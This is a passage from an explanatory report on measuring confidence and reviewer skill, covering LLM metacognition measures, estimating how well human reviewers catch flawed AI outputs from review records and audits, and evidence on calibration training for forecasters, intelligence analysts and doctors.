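*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on language models, interprets an M-ratio above 1 in the usual way, as meaning that confidence draws on information the decision didn't use. Rahnev's warning applies here too, especially since tests of AI models often mix questions of very different difficulty.

Meta-d' suits decisions with two options, such as accepting or rejecting an output. It is undefined when a model answers open-ended questions, because there are no two curves to compare. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) therefore measured how much information a model's confidence carries about whether its answer is right. Across four models and 224,000 trials, the best model's confidence carried about twice as much information as the worst's, and accuracy did not predict which models scored well on this measure. For systems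 that act on a model's confidence, the paper recommends choosing the model with more informative confidence over the one with better calibration, which is the same choice as preferring C to D.

An earlier version of that paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Most of this pattern came from the automatic scorer, which was biased by answer length, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers relabelled the answers. Mistakes in a test's answer key especially distort these measures, because they make a reviewer who was confidently right appear confidently wrong.

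## Estimating reviewer skill from everyday review records

Review software usually records who accepted or rejected each output, how long the decision took and whether the reviewer changed anything. These records take little effort to collect and cover thousands of real decisions, which a test with planted errors cannot do. But they don't show which outputs were flawed, so they aren't enough to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

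### What a rejection rate can reveal

The share of outputs that a reviewer rejects, often called the override rate, depends on prevalence (p), the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F):

$$R = pH + (1-p)F$$

The records contain only R, and very different situations can produce the same value.

| | Prevalence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 12.5% | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
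| Reviewer B | 5% | 60% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Someone who rejects at random | Any | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Changes in the rejection rate can also have different causes. If the AI improved and prevalence fell from 5% to 1%, B's rejection rate would fall from 12.5% to 10.5%. It would fall just as far if the AI stayed the same and B began to accept 16% of outputs unread, which would cut B's hit rate from 60% to 50%.

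A high rejection rate doesn't prove good oversight either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) therefore uses the override rate together with the accuracy of overrides as signs of well-judged trust, but the records don't show accuracy.

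The rejection rate becomes more useful once a test with known errors has measured H and F. The equation then gives the prevalence:

$$p = \frac{R - F}{H - F}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalent correction when an AI model does the judging. For B, the correction gives an estimated prevalence of (0.125 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 5%. But the estimate is very sensitive to F when errors are rare. If B's measured false-alarm rate had been 12% instead of 10%, the estimate would have been 1%.

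### Speed and agreement

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval time, edit rate, rejection rate and checks on a sample of reviews as evidence that people are really reviewing an AI's proposals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant. These are good reasons to look more closely at a reviewer, but someone who has become faster may simply have learned where errors tend to be.

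Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote about 22% fewer comments as they gained experience. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers got used to approving the AI's code and inspected it less.

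However, Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and they acknowledge that the AI agents may have improved. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because reviewers often comment on things they want changed, and even attentive reviewers would find less to change. They also found that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

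Review times are also hard to interpret. The median delay between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time the code spent waiting in a queue, so the increase may not reflect greater care. Approval logs, by contrast, can make reviewers look less watchful than they are. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the coding agent more often, and a log of approvals alone would omit those interruptions.

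Agreement between reviewers can also mislead, because reviewers may make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each catch 300 of 500 flawed outputs. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both catch about 180, and their many disagreements will show that each is missing a lot. If they miss the same 200, they will agree about all 500, and comparing their answers won't reveal the misses. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version of this for AI models that label the same items. If the models' errors may be related in any way, their answers are compatible with any prevalence from 0% to 100%, unless outside evidence shows how accurate the models are.

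### Why misses stay hidden

Rejected outputs are often checked again because someone has to fix them, but accepted outputs usually aren't. Suppose Reviewer B has judged 10,000 outputs, 500 of which are flawed.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Sound | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Rechecking all 1,250 outputs that B rejected would show that B was right to reject 300 of them (24%), but it would not reveal the 200 errors B missed. If customers later complained about 20 of those, B would seem to have caught 300 of 320 errors, or 94%, when B actually caught 300 of 500, or 60%.

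Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the people who had a biopsy are typical of their groups, the scan detected about 67 cancers and missed about 50 among all 500 people, so its real hit rate is 57%.

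The false-alarm rate is also distorted, at 42% among people who had a biopsy but about 9% after the correction. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern, in which checking only the positives makes a test look better at finding disease and worse at clearing healthy people.

The correction works only if the 40 are typical. If doctors ordered those biopsies because the patients had other symptoms, the correction would overstate the number of missed cancers. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) therefore stresses that analysts must know why some results are missing before they choose a correction. An organisation that audits its reviewers can avoid the problem by choosing at random which accepted outputs to check.

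### A random audit of accepted outputs

In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) describe such an audit for algorithms that search medical records. They check every case the algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest. An audit of a reviewer would likewise recheck every output the reviewer rejected and a random sample of those the reviewer accepted.

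Suppose a random check of 400 of B's 8,750 accepted outputs finds 9 flawed, about the number to be expected. The estimated number of misses and the hit rate are then

$$\text{misses} = 8{,}750 \times \frac{9}{400} \approx 197, \qquad H = \frac{300}{300 + 197} \approx 60\%$$

This is close to the truth, but partly by luck. Finding 9 flaws in 400 is compatible with a true rate from 1.0% to 4.2%, or about 90 to 370 misses. B's hit rate could therefore be anywhere from about 45% to 77%. The false-alarm rate stays at about 10% across that range, because a few hundred misses barely change the number of sound outputs. B's d' could be from 1.1 to 2.0, and c from +0.7 to +0.3.

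A larger audit narrows the range, though slowly.

| Accepted outputs checked | Flaws found | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9 | 45% to 77% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 50% to 70% |
| 2,000 | 46 | 53% to 67% |

(The intervals for the larger audits are slightly too wide, because they ignore the fact that the audit covers a sizeable part of all the accepted outputs.)

About 50 planted errors would give roughly the same precision as the audit of 400, but they would measure how well B catches planted errors rather than the AI's own. Even if the audit found no flaws, B could still have missed nearly 80 errors, which would put the hit rate at 79%.

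Tang and colleagues tested the method on an algorithm for detecting the return of breast cancer, using records that people had already checked in full. In one analysis of 2,503 patients, the algorithm's true hit rate was 63%. They repeatedly drew random samples of 125 patients the algorithm had not flagged and used each sample to estimate the hit rate. The average estimate was 66%, close to the true rate, but the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 45% to 87%.

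These calculations assume that the auditors make no mistakes. If they wrongly called 1% of sound outputs flawed, they would report about 13 flaws instead of 9 in the audit of 400, and B's estimated hit rate would fall to 51%. Someone should therefore confirm every apparent miss. The auditors also shouldn't know whether B accepted or rejected an output, so accepted and rejected outputs should be mixed together.

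*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends testing a sample of decisions and logging the reasons each time a reviewer overrides an AI. Auditors can then tell real hits from rejections made for the wrong reason.

### Targeting the audit

An audit can also check a larger share of the outputs where misses are more likely. Suppose an automated checker flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to B's. It will flag 1,870 of the accepted outputs, including 160 of the 200 misses, and leave 6,880 unflagged, including the other 40 misses.

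The most efficient way to divide the audit, called Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample proportional to

$$N_g\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$$

where N is the size of the group and p is the share of it that is flawed. Here the two groups come out equal, so the auditors should check 200 outputs from each. They would expect to find about 17 flaws among the flagged outputs and one among the rest. Each flaw in the flagged group represents 1,870/200, or about 9 misses, and each flaw in the other group represents about 34. This reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses from 64 to 50, roughly what a random audit of 620 would achieve.

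Auditors still have to sample the unflagged outputs. If they checked only the flagged ones, they would overlook 40 misses and estimate B's hit rate at 65%.

In practice, the benefit can be much smaller. The auditors don't know in advance how many flaws each group contains, and the checker may overlook the same errors as the reviewer. Tang and colleagues used a first round of checks to decide how to target the second. In their simulations, this narrowed the intervals by only about 4% on average, even when the risk score strongly predicted misses. With the breast-cancer records, there was no consistent improvement.

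### A study of 483 bookkeepers

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, tested whether everyday records can identify the best reviewers. They used six months of data from an accounting system in which an AI categorises transactions and bookkeepers confirm or correct its choices. The data cover 541,621 review events from 483 reviewers, who confirmed the AI's choice 71% of the time. Since bookkeepers may know some clients' books better than others, they scored each reviewer separately for each client. They kept the 3,579 reviewer-client pairs with at least 20 events.

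Each pair got a behavioural score with three parts. Review time had a weight of 0.4, with full marks for an average of 30 to 300 seconds. Rarely reversing one's own decisions and consistency, meaning long runs of the same decision, each had a weight of 0.3. The measure of quality was survival, the share of a pair's corrections that no other reviewer later overturned.

Survival was lower for pairs with high scores (68.8%) than for pairs with low scores (98.7%), the opposite of what the score should predict. Among the pairs that seldom reversed their own decisions, Sinha and Pandey then labeled those with survival of at least 85% "experts" and the rest "overconfident".

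| | Pairs | Behavioural score | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts" | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| "Overconfident" | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

The gap in survival between the two groups is largely circular, because the researchers used survival to form them. The difference in behavioural scores and the earlier comparison between high and low scorers are not circular. But both depend on whether survival is a good measure of quality, and there are strong reasons to doubt that.

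A correction can survive because it was right or because nobody looked at it again. Of Reviewer B's 1,250 rejections, 76% were wrong. If colleagues rechecked 5% of the rejections and overturned every wrong one they saw, about 96% would still survive. The survival rate also leaves out misses, since it counts only corrections. A bookkeeper who corrected one glaring error and missed a hundred others would have a perfect survival rate.

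The "overconfident" group also seems to have made oddly few corrections. Across the whole system, reviewers made roughly 157,000 corrections and about 98.4% survived, so colleagues overturned only about 2,500. Even if all of those belonged to the 577 "overconfident" pairs, each pair would have made only about five corrections on average, compared with about 44 for a typical pair. This may be because the analysis gave pairs with no corrections a survival of 0%. Such pairs would also score highly for consistency, because they confirmed everything. Their reviewers might be inattentive, or the AI might have made few mistakes for those clients, but they would not have confidently made bad corrections.

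No one asked the bookkeepers how confident they were, either. Sinha and Pandey infer overconfidence from behaviour, and say that this group worked faster and did not deliberate. But their score gives only half marks for average review times under 10 seconds, so a high score is not evidence of haste. They define calibration as correcting the AI when, and only when, it is wrong. A reviewer who does this has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, which is skill at the task, not calibration in the usual sense.

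Sinha and Pandey also conclude that calibration is a stable trait that people don't acquire on the job, because survival stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from a pair's first week to beyond its sixteenth. But survival was already so close to 100% that reviewers could have learned to catch many more errors without any change in this measure. The study also counted experience from zero with each new client, so a bookkeeper with ten years' experience could count as a beginner. And a flat average doesn't show that individuals stayed the same, since some may have improved while others got worse.

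In another check, Sinha and Pandey estimated how much each of 120 pairs contributed to a reproduction of the accounting AI. The estimates rose with the number of labels a pair supplied but were unrelated to survival or any other measure of quality. The researchers attribute this to the system's use of majority votes, in which removing one reviewer seldom changes the result. That explanation is plausible, but survival still has no independent confirmation. Both researchers work for Docyt, which runs the system, but they deserve credit for publishing the failure of their own behavioural score.

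The study supports a modest warning against ranking reviewers by speed, consistency and self-correction without checking whether they are right. The same records may be more useful for choosing what to audit. Sinha and Pandey trained a model to predict which of the AI's choices bookkeepers would confirm, and its predictions were much better than those based on the AI's own confidence (an AUC of 0.845 against 0.662). An organisation could use such predictions to find suspicious outputs that a reviewer accepted, although a model trained on reviewers' corrections is unlikely to flag the kinds of error that all the reviewers miss.

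The claim about a stable trait needs different evidence, namely confidence ratings from the same reviewers at several points in time, on outputs with known answers. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that even a trait that doesn't change with ordinary experience might respond to deliberate feedback.

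## Calibration training in forecasting and intelligence analysis

Forecasters and intelligence analysts have to judge how likely things are, and researchers have spent decades trying to teach people to do this better. Most courses try to reduce overconfidence. The easiest way to do that is to report less confidence, which doesn't require getting better at telling which judgements to doubt. A better calibration score after a course may therefore come from an improvement in that skill or only from lower confidence.

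### What the training consists of

Most courses centre on practice. Learners answer questions with known answers and state how sure they are. For true-or-false statements, they give a confidence from 50% to 100%. Other questions ask for a range that the learner is 90% sure contains the answer, such as a range of years for Shakespeare's birth.

Learners then get feedback. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, distinguish three kinds.

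| Feedback | What the learner finds out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether one particular answer was right | "That statement was false" |
| Performance | How good the learner's judgements are in general | "When you said 80%, you were right 65% of the time" |
| Environmental | Something about the subject | "A high fever is associated with pneumonia" |

Performance feedback lets people correct their stated confidence. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives the example of someone who learns that they are right only 65% of the time when they say "80%", and starts saying "65%" instead. As with Reviewer D's training course, this improves calibration without helping anyone identify which answers are wrong.

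Some courses also teach ways to question an estimate. In the equivalent-bet test, a learner who is 80% sure of an answer imagines two ways to win $1,000. One pays if the answer is right, and the other pays if the learner spins a wheel that has an 80% chance of winning and it wins. A learner who would rather spin the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the number. One who would rather bet on the answer should raise it. The learner repeats this until the two bets seem equally good. For a 90% range, the learner tests each end separately, aiming to be 95% sure that the true value is above the low end and 95% sure that it is below the high end.

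Another technique is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised for planning projects. The learner assumes that the answer is wrong, thinks of plausible reasons why, and adjusts the estimate. This usually lowers confidence, whereas the equivalent-bet test can move it in either direction.

### Why lower confidence can look like better calibration

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. A course that only teaches people to take 10 points off every confidence rating may therefore reduce their overconfidence on hard questions, but it would tend to make their underconfidence on easy ones worse.

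| | Answers right | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 60% | 75% | 65% | +15 | +5 |
| Easy questions | 90% | 85% | 75% | −5 | −15 |

The course looks very successful on a test of hard questions and harmful on a test of easy ones. Someone who had become better at monitoring their judgements would lower their confidence on the hard questions and raise it on the easy ones.

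Better resolution, which forecasting researchers often call discrimination, is another sign of real improvement. Resolution is close to metacognitive sensitivity when people rate confidence in their own answers, but when they forecast events, better resolution may just mean that they know more about the subject.

Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and discrimination improve together by giving people either performance feedback or environmental feedback on judgements about art history. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Environmental feedback improved discrimination but made people more overconfident. They concluded that the two abilities need separate training.

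Earlier studies mostly fit this pattern. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and discussed their results with a researcher after each session. As Stone and Opel describe it, calibration clearly improved, mostly after the first session, but discrimination did not. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff noted that the training did not always generalise. In Benson and Önkal's 1992 experiment on football forecasts, feedback about calibration improved only calibration, and feedback about discrimination improved neither.

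Calibration can also improve because the task has become easier. In another experiment that Stone and Opel review, people learned to tell European handwriting from American by studying samples. They got 71% right, compared with 51% for people who had not seen the samples. They were also better calibrated, but the hard–easy effect could account for that, since people are usually best calibrated when they get 70–80% right.

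### Seventy intelligence analysts

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a commercial online course from Hubbard Decision Research on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours, includes six practice tests with outcome and performance feedback, and teaches the equivalent-bet test and the premortem.

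The analysts took one test about a week before the course and another a few days after it. Each test had 20 true-or-false statements comparing the populations of two urban areas, and 20 questions asking for a 90% range for the population of one area. The course used general-knowledge questions on many subjects.

Averaged over the two tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1. But the average hides errors in opposite directions. Kelly and Mandel's averages and test statistics imply roughly these results for each task:

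| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 90% ranges that contained the answer | 38% | 74% |
| Overconfidence on ranges | 52 points | 16 points |
| True-or-false answers that were right | 80% | 76% |
| Average confidence in true-or-false answers | 70% | 62% |
| Underconfidence on true-or-false questions | 10 points | 14 points |

The analysts were far too confident in their ranges before the course and much less overconfident afterwards. They were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. The course would therefore have looked excellent in a test of ranges alone and harmful in a test of true-or-false questions alone. Kelly and Mandel conclude that it mainly lowered confidence and did not improve the analysts' ability to monitor their own judgements.

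The course content makes this plausible. The course repeatedly taught that most people are overconfident, and its examples showed two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. It also instructed learners to start with extremely wide ranges. The test counted how many ranges contained the answer and did not penalize width, so analysts could improve their scores a lot just by following that instruction.

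The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking a similar test twice. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement on ranges, but it could explain the 4-point change on the true-or-false questions.

Kelly and Mandel also found that analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. The correlation was −0.06 for the size of their calibration errors and −0.10 for the change in over- or underconfidence. They see this as further evidence against a general improvement in monitoring. But a general habit of stating lower confidence should also have produced a correlation. The test was also too short to reliably show a correlation, because chance makes a person's score on 20 true-or-false questions vary by about 9 points.

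A more direct test would check whether the analysts' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones better after the course. Kelly and Mandel measured only the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which cannot show whether this discrimination improved. It may have improved even if confidence fell too far. Their data are public, so other researchers could check, although 20 questions per person would allow them to compare only group averages.

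### A two-minute briefing for officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports surveys in which 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about international affairs were true. Each survey had 30 to 40 statements. The officials were overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time.

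Friedman randomly chose some of the officials to read a briefing before they started. It said that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything. Officials spent an average of two minutes reading it. The 689 who received the briefing had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not. The briefing improved scores, but both averages were worse than the 0.250 the officials would have got by answering 50% every time.

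Friedman estimates that greater caution accounts for 91% of the improvement, with a 95% interval of 65% to 148%. (A share above 100% would mean that the briefing made the estimates slightly worse in other ways.) A simple calculation also suggests that caution is enough to explain the result. If every estimate moves towards 50%, keeping a fraction k of its original distance, the Brier score changes from B to

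$$B_{\text{new}} = 0.25 + k(B - 0.25) - k(1-k)M$$

where M is the mean squared distance of the original estimates from 50%. The average distance was 0.28 without the briefing and 0.23 with it, so k is about 0.82. M must be at least 0.28², or 0.078. Starting from 0.291, the formula gives a new score of 0.272 or better. Mechanically pulling the untrained officials' estimates towards 50% would therefore have helped at least as much as the briefing did.

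The officials had useful knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. A two-minute warning is well worth giving to people like this. But it shifts everyone's confidence in the same direction, and on the true-or-false questions in Kelly and Mandel's study it would probably have made the analysts' judgments worse. The experiment also can't show how long the effect lasts, because each official took only one survey.

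### Feedback without an instructor

Software can give feedback to many more people than an instructor can. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) argues that learners should be able to tell at a glance whether they made a good prediction, because having to puzzle over a score may slow learning.

*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested a scoring rule designed to be easy to understand. In two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, people chose which of two urban areas had more inhabitants and stated their confidence. One group got no feedback. A second group learned after each question whether their answer was right, and after each block what percentage they had got right. A third group also received a score for each answer and learned after each block how over- or underconfident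 they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

This result is hard to dismiss because the experiments were large. One possible explanation is that many participants had little overconfidence to correct, since Kelly and Mandel's analysts were underconfident on the same kind of question. Another is that people need help using their scores. Martin and Mandel note that the methods known to work usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators.

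Other automated training has had modest success. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of their training, which took less than half an hour, slightly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The training was not about football, so the benefit seems to have carried over to a new subject. The researchers regard the result only as a proof of concept. Lower confidence alone could have produced the better Brier scores, so they are not evidence of better discrimination.

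*Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023) tested individual feedback on people's forecasts about baseball games or modified blackjack. The training lowered confidence, which in the blackjack experiment reduced overconfidence and improved calibration overall. Stone and colleagues conclude only that such feedback can make initially overconfident forecasters less confident. That is also the safest interpretation of the football study.

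### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that training can do more than lower confidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers forecast, for example, whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned some of them to a training course that took no more than an hour.

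*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the course, which taught people to watch for overconfidence and other biases. It also taught them ways to make better forecasts, such as looking at how often similar events had happened before, averaging independent estimates, using statistical models and updating their forecasts when new evidence appeared. Later versions added advice on political analysis.

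Trained forecasters who worked alone had better Brier scores in all four years.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The project summed the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as large as the other Brier scores in this report. Answering 50% every time would score 0.50. Unlike Friedman's officials, even the untrained forecasters did better than that.

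Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, show how much of the benefit came from lower confidence. They analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over the first three years of the competition. For each forecast, they took the outcome the forecaster thought most likely and compared the probability given to it with how often such outcomes happened.

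| | Average confidence | Forecasts that were right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Among people working alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. The results for teams were similar. Lowering the probability of the most likely outcome normally still leaves it the most likely, so lower confidence alone can't explain the rise in accuracy. About a third of the reduction in overconfidence therefore seems to have come from better forecasts. But if the forecasters were spread evenly over the four groups, the rise in accuracy was only about one and a half standard errors.

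The benefit lasted throughout each forecasting year of about nine months. Everyone also received regular scores, which may have helped maintain it. However, forecasters with two or three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one, so practice and scores alone do not seem to have had the same effect as the course.

### Where the extra accuracy may have come from

In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters which of the course's principles they had used. Forecasts that drew on comparisons with similar past events were the most accurate. This is only a correlation, and such comparisons may be easiest to find for questions that are easy to answer.

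Trained forecasters also revisited questions more often. In the first year, they made an average of 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained forecasters, and this explained part of their advantage. In the same analysis, this effect was not significant in the second or fourth year.

*How does training improve individual forecasts?* (Karimi Motahhar and Gruca, 2025) excludes the effect of later updates by examining only people's first forecast on each question. It covers 39,481 forecasts by 851 people over two years. It distinguishes two kinds of bias. With compensatory bias, a forecaster's errors go in opposite directions at the two ends of the probability scale. For example, events they call 10% likely happen more often than that, and events they call 90% likely happen less often. With non-compensatory bias, the forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low across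 the whole scale.

Training reduced compensatory bias in both years, but it reduced non-compensatory bias, a lean in one direction, only in the second. Less extreme forecasts could explain the drop in compensatory bias. Correcting a lean takes more, such as a better idea of how often such events happen. Friedman's officials had this kind of lean. When he asked one group about a statement and another about its opposite, the average probabilities added up to 110%. Moving every estimate closer to 50% would shrink that excess without removing its cause.

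Both kinds of bias are forms of miscalibration, so this analysis doesn't show whether discrimination improved. But Chang and colleagues say training improved resolution, citing an earlier analysis of the project's first two years.

### Separating bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used a statistical model to divide forecasters' errors into partial information, noise and bias. Suppose someone has to estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. If they see only the first toss, they have partial information. If they see a toss of an unrelated coin and mistakenly take it into account, their forecast contains noise. If they think the coin favours heads, their forecast is biased.

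In the model, each event has a hidden value, Z\*, with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster's probability depends on their impression of that value, Z. The three parts are

$$\text{bias} = E[Z] - E[Z^*], \qquad \gamma = \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{Var}(Z) - \gamma$$

where γ is information and δ is noise. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before the answers were known.

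| | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained | In a team, untrained | In a team, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Information | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The researchers designed the training to reduce bias, but it mostly reduced noise. For people working alone, less noise improved the Brier score by 6.2% and less bias by 0.8%, while information made no difference. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the course helped people turn vague impressions such as "very likely" into consistent numbers. A forecaster who understands that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% means only 9 to 1 is less likely to choose between them arbitrarily.

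However, overconfidence counts as noise in the model, because overconfident forecasts vary more than the forecaster's information justifies. People who simply made less extreme forecasts would also appear less noisy, so the fall in noise doesn't show whether training did more than lower confidence.

The correlation between the forecaster's impression and the hidden value is more informative:

$$\rho = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma + \delta}}$$

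Making every forecast less extreme by the same proportion on the model's scale leaves ρ unchanged, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. From the published estimates, ρ rises with training from about 0.30 to 0.33 for people working alone and from about 0.28 to 0.38 for teams. Trained forecasters thus seem to have discriminated better, meaning that their probabilities followed events more closely. The evidence is weaker for people working alone, because the estimated change in information is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, enough to remove almost all their gain.

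The bias estimates also suggest that trained forecasters did not just move everything towards 50%. The questions were about changes to the status quo, which happened only about 19% of the time, and untrained forecasters already overestimated how likely these changes were. If moving towards 50% had caused the whole fall in noise among people working alone, their bias would have risen from 0.46 to about 0.50, but it stayed about the same. They may have moved towards 19% instead, which the advice to look at similar past events would encourage.

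The Good Judgment Project's training therefore probably did more than lower confidence. But the extra benefit may have come from its advice on making forecasts rather than its lessons about confidence. This would fit Stone and Opel's finding that teaching people about the subject improves their discrimination, while feedback on their own performance reduces their overconfidence. The project tested the course as a whole, so its results can't show which parts worked.

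Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty of the questions in both the training and the test, which would help to separate the explanations. After training on hard questions, people who had learned only to be less sure would be underconfident on easy ones, while those who had learned to monitor their judgements would become more confident when the questions got easier.

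## Feedback and calibration training in medicine

Like reviewers of AI output, doctors judge many ambiguous cases, see few serious findings, and often find out late, or never, whether they were right. In high-income countries, about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Look how far we have come*, an article on training people who read mammograms. With so few cancers to count, an audit can take several years to show how good a reader is.

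Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, used three years of records to measure how well American radiologists read mammograms at work. The 58 radiologists with enough cancers to estimate a hit rate had read an average of only 26 mammograms from women with cancer. With so few cases, a hit rate of 87%, about the average, is uncertain by 13 points either way. Many American radiologists also don't do the follow-up tests on the women they recall, so they have little chance to learn what the tests found.

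### Confidence in easy and hard cases

When cases get harder, doctors' accuracy falls much more than their confidence. In an American experiment, 118 general internists diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. They correctly diagnosed 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors also requested fewer further tests, though such tests might have revealed their mistakes.

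Other professions show a similar pattern. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, average confidence on seven cases ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, physiotherapists' average confidence was 76 on an easy case and 63 on a difficult one. Nearly all agreed on the diagnosis of the easy case, but no more than 42% chose the same diagnosis for the difficult one, so at most 42% can have been right.

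These averages compare cases, though, and a doctor who is overconfident about hard cases can still be less sure when wrong. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of facial melanoma, reports that participants were right more often when they felt confident. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, medical residents' average confidence barely predicted which of them were more accurate (R² = 0.03). But they rated the cases they got wrong as more complex than those they got right, so they had some sense of where they might be mistaken.

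### Telling doctors whether they were right

Three Dutch trials tested a simple remedy, which was to give doctors or students feedback after each diagnosis.

Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, had 42 specialists and 43 medical students diagnose three written cases. Half of the participants saw the correct diagnosis after each case. Everyone then diagnosed three new cases without feedback. The researchers scored accuracy and confidence as 0, 0.5 or 1 and took the average gap between them as the calibration error. It was 0.18 for participants who had received feedback and 0.26 for those who had not, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). Accuracy did not differ between these two groups.

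The cases were easy, and participants scored 79% on average. If the last three cases were typical, someone who claimed high confidence in every diagnosis would have had a calibration error of about 0.21. Participants could therefore have improved just by learning that they were usually right, without getting better at spotting their mistakes.

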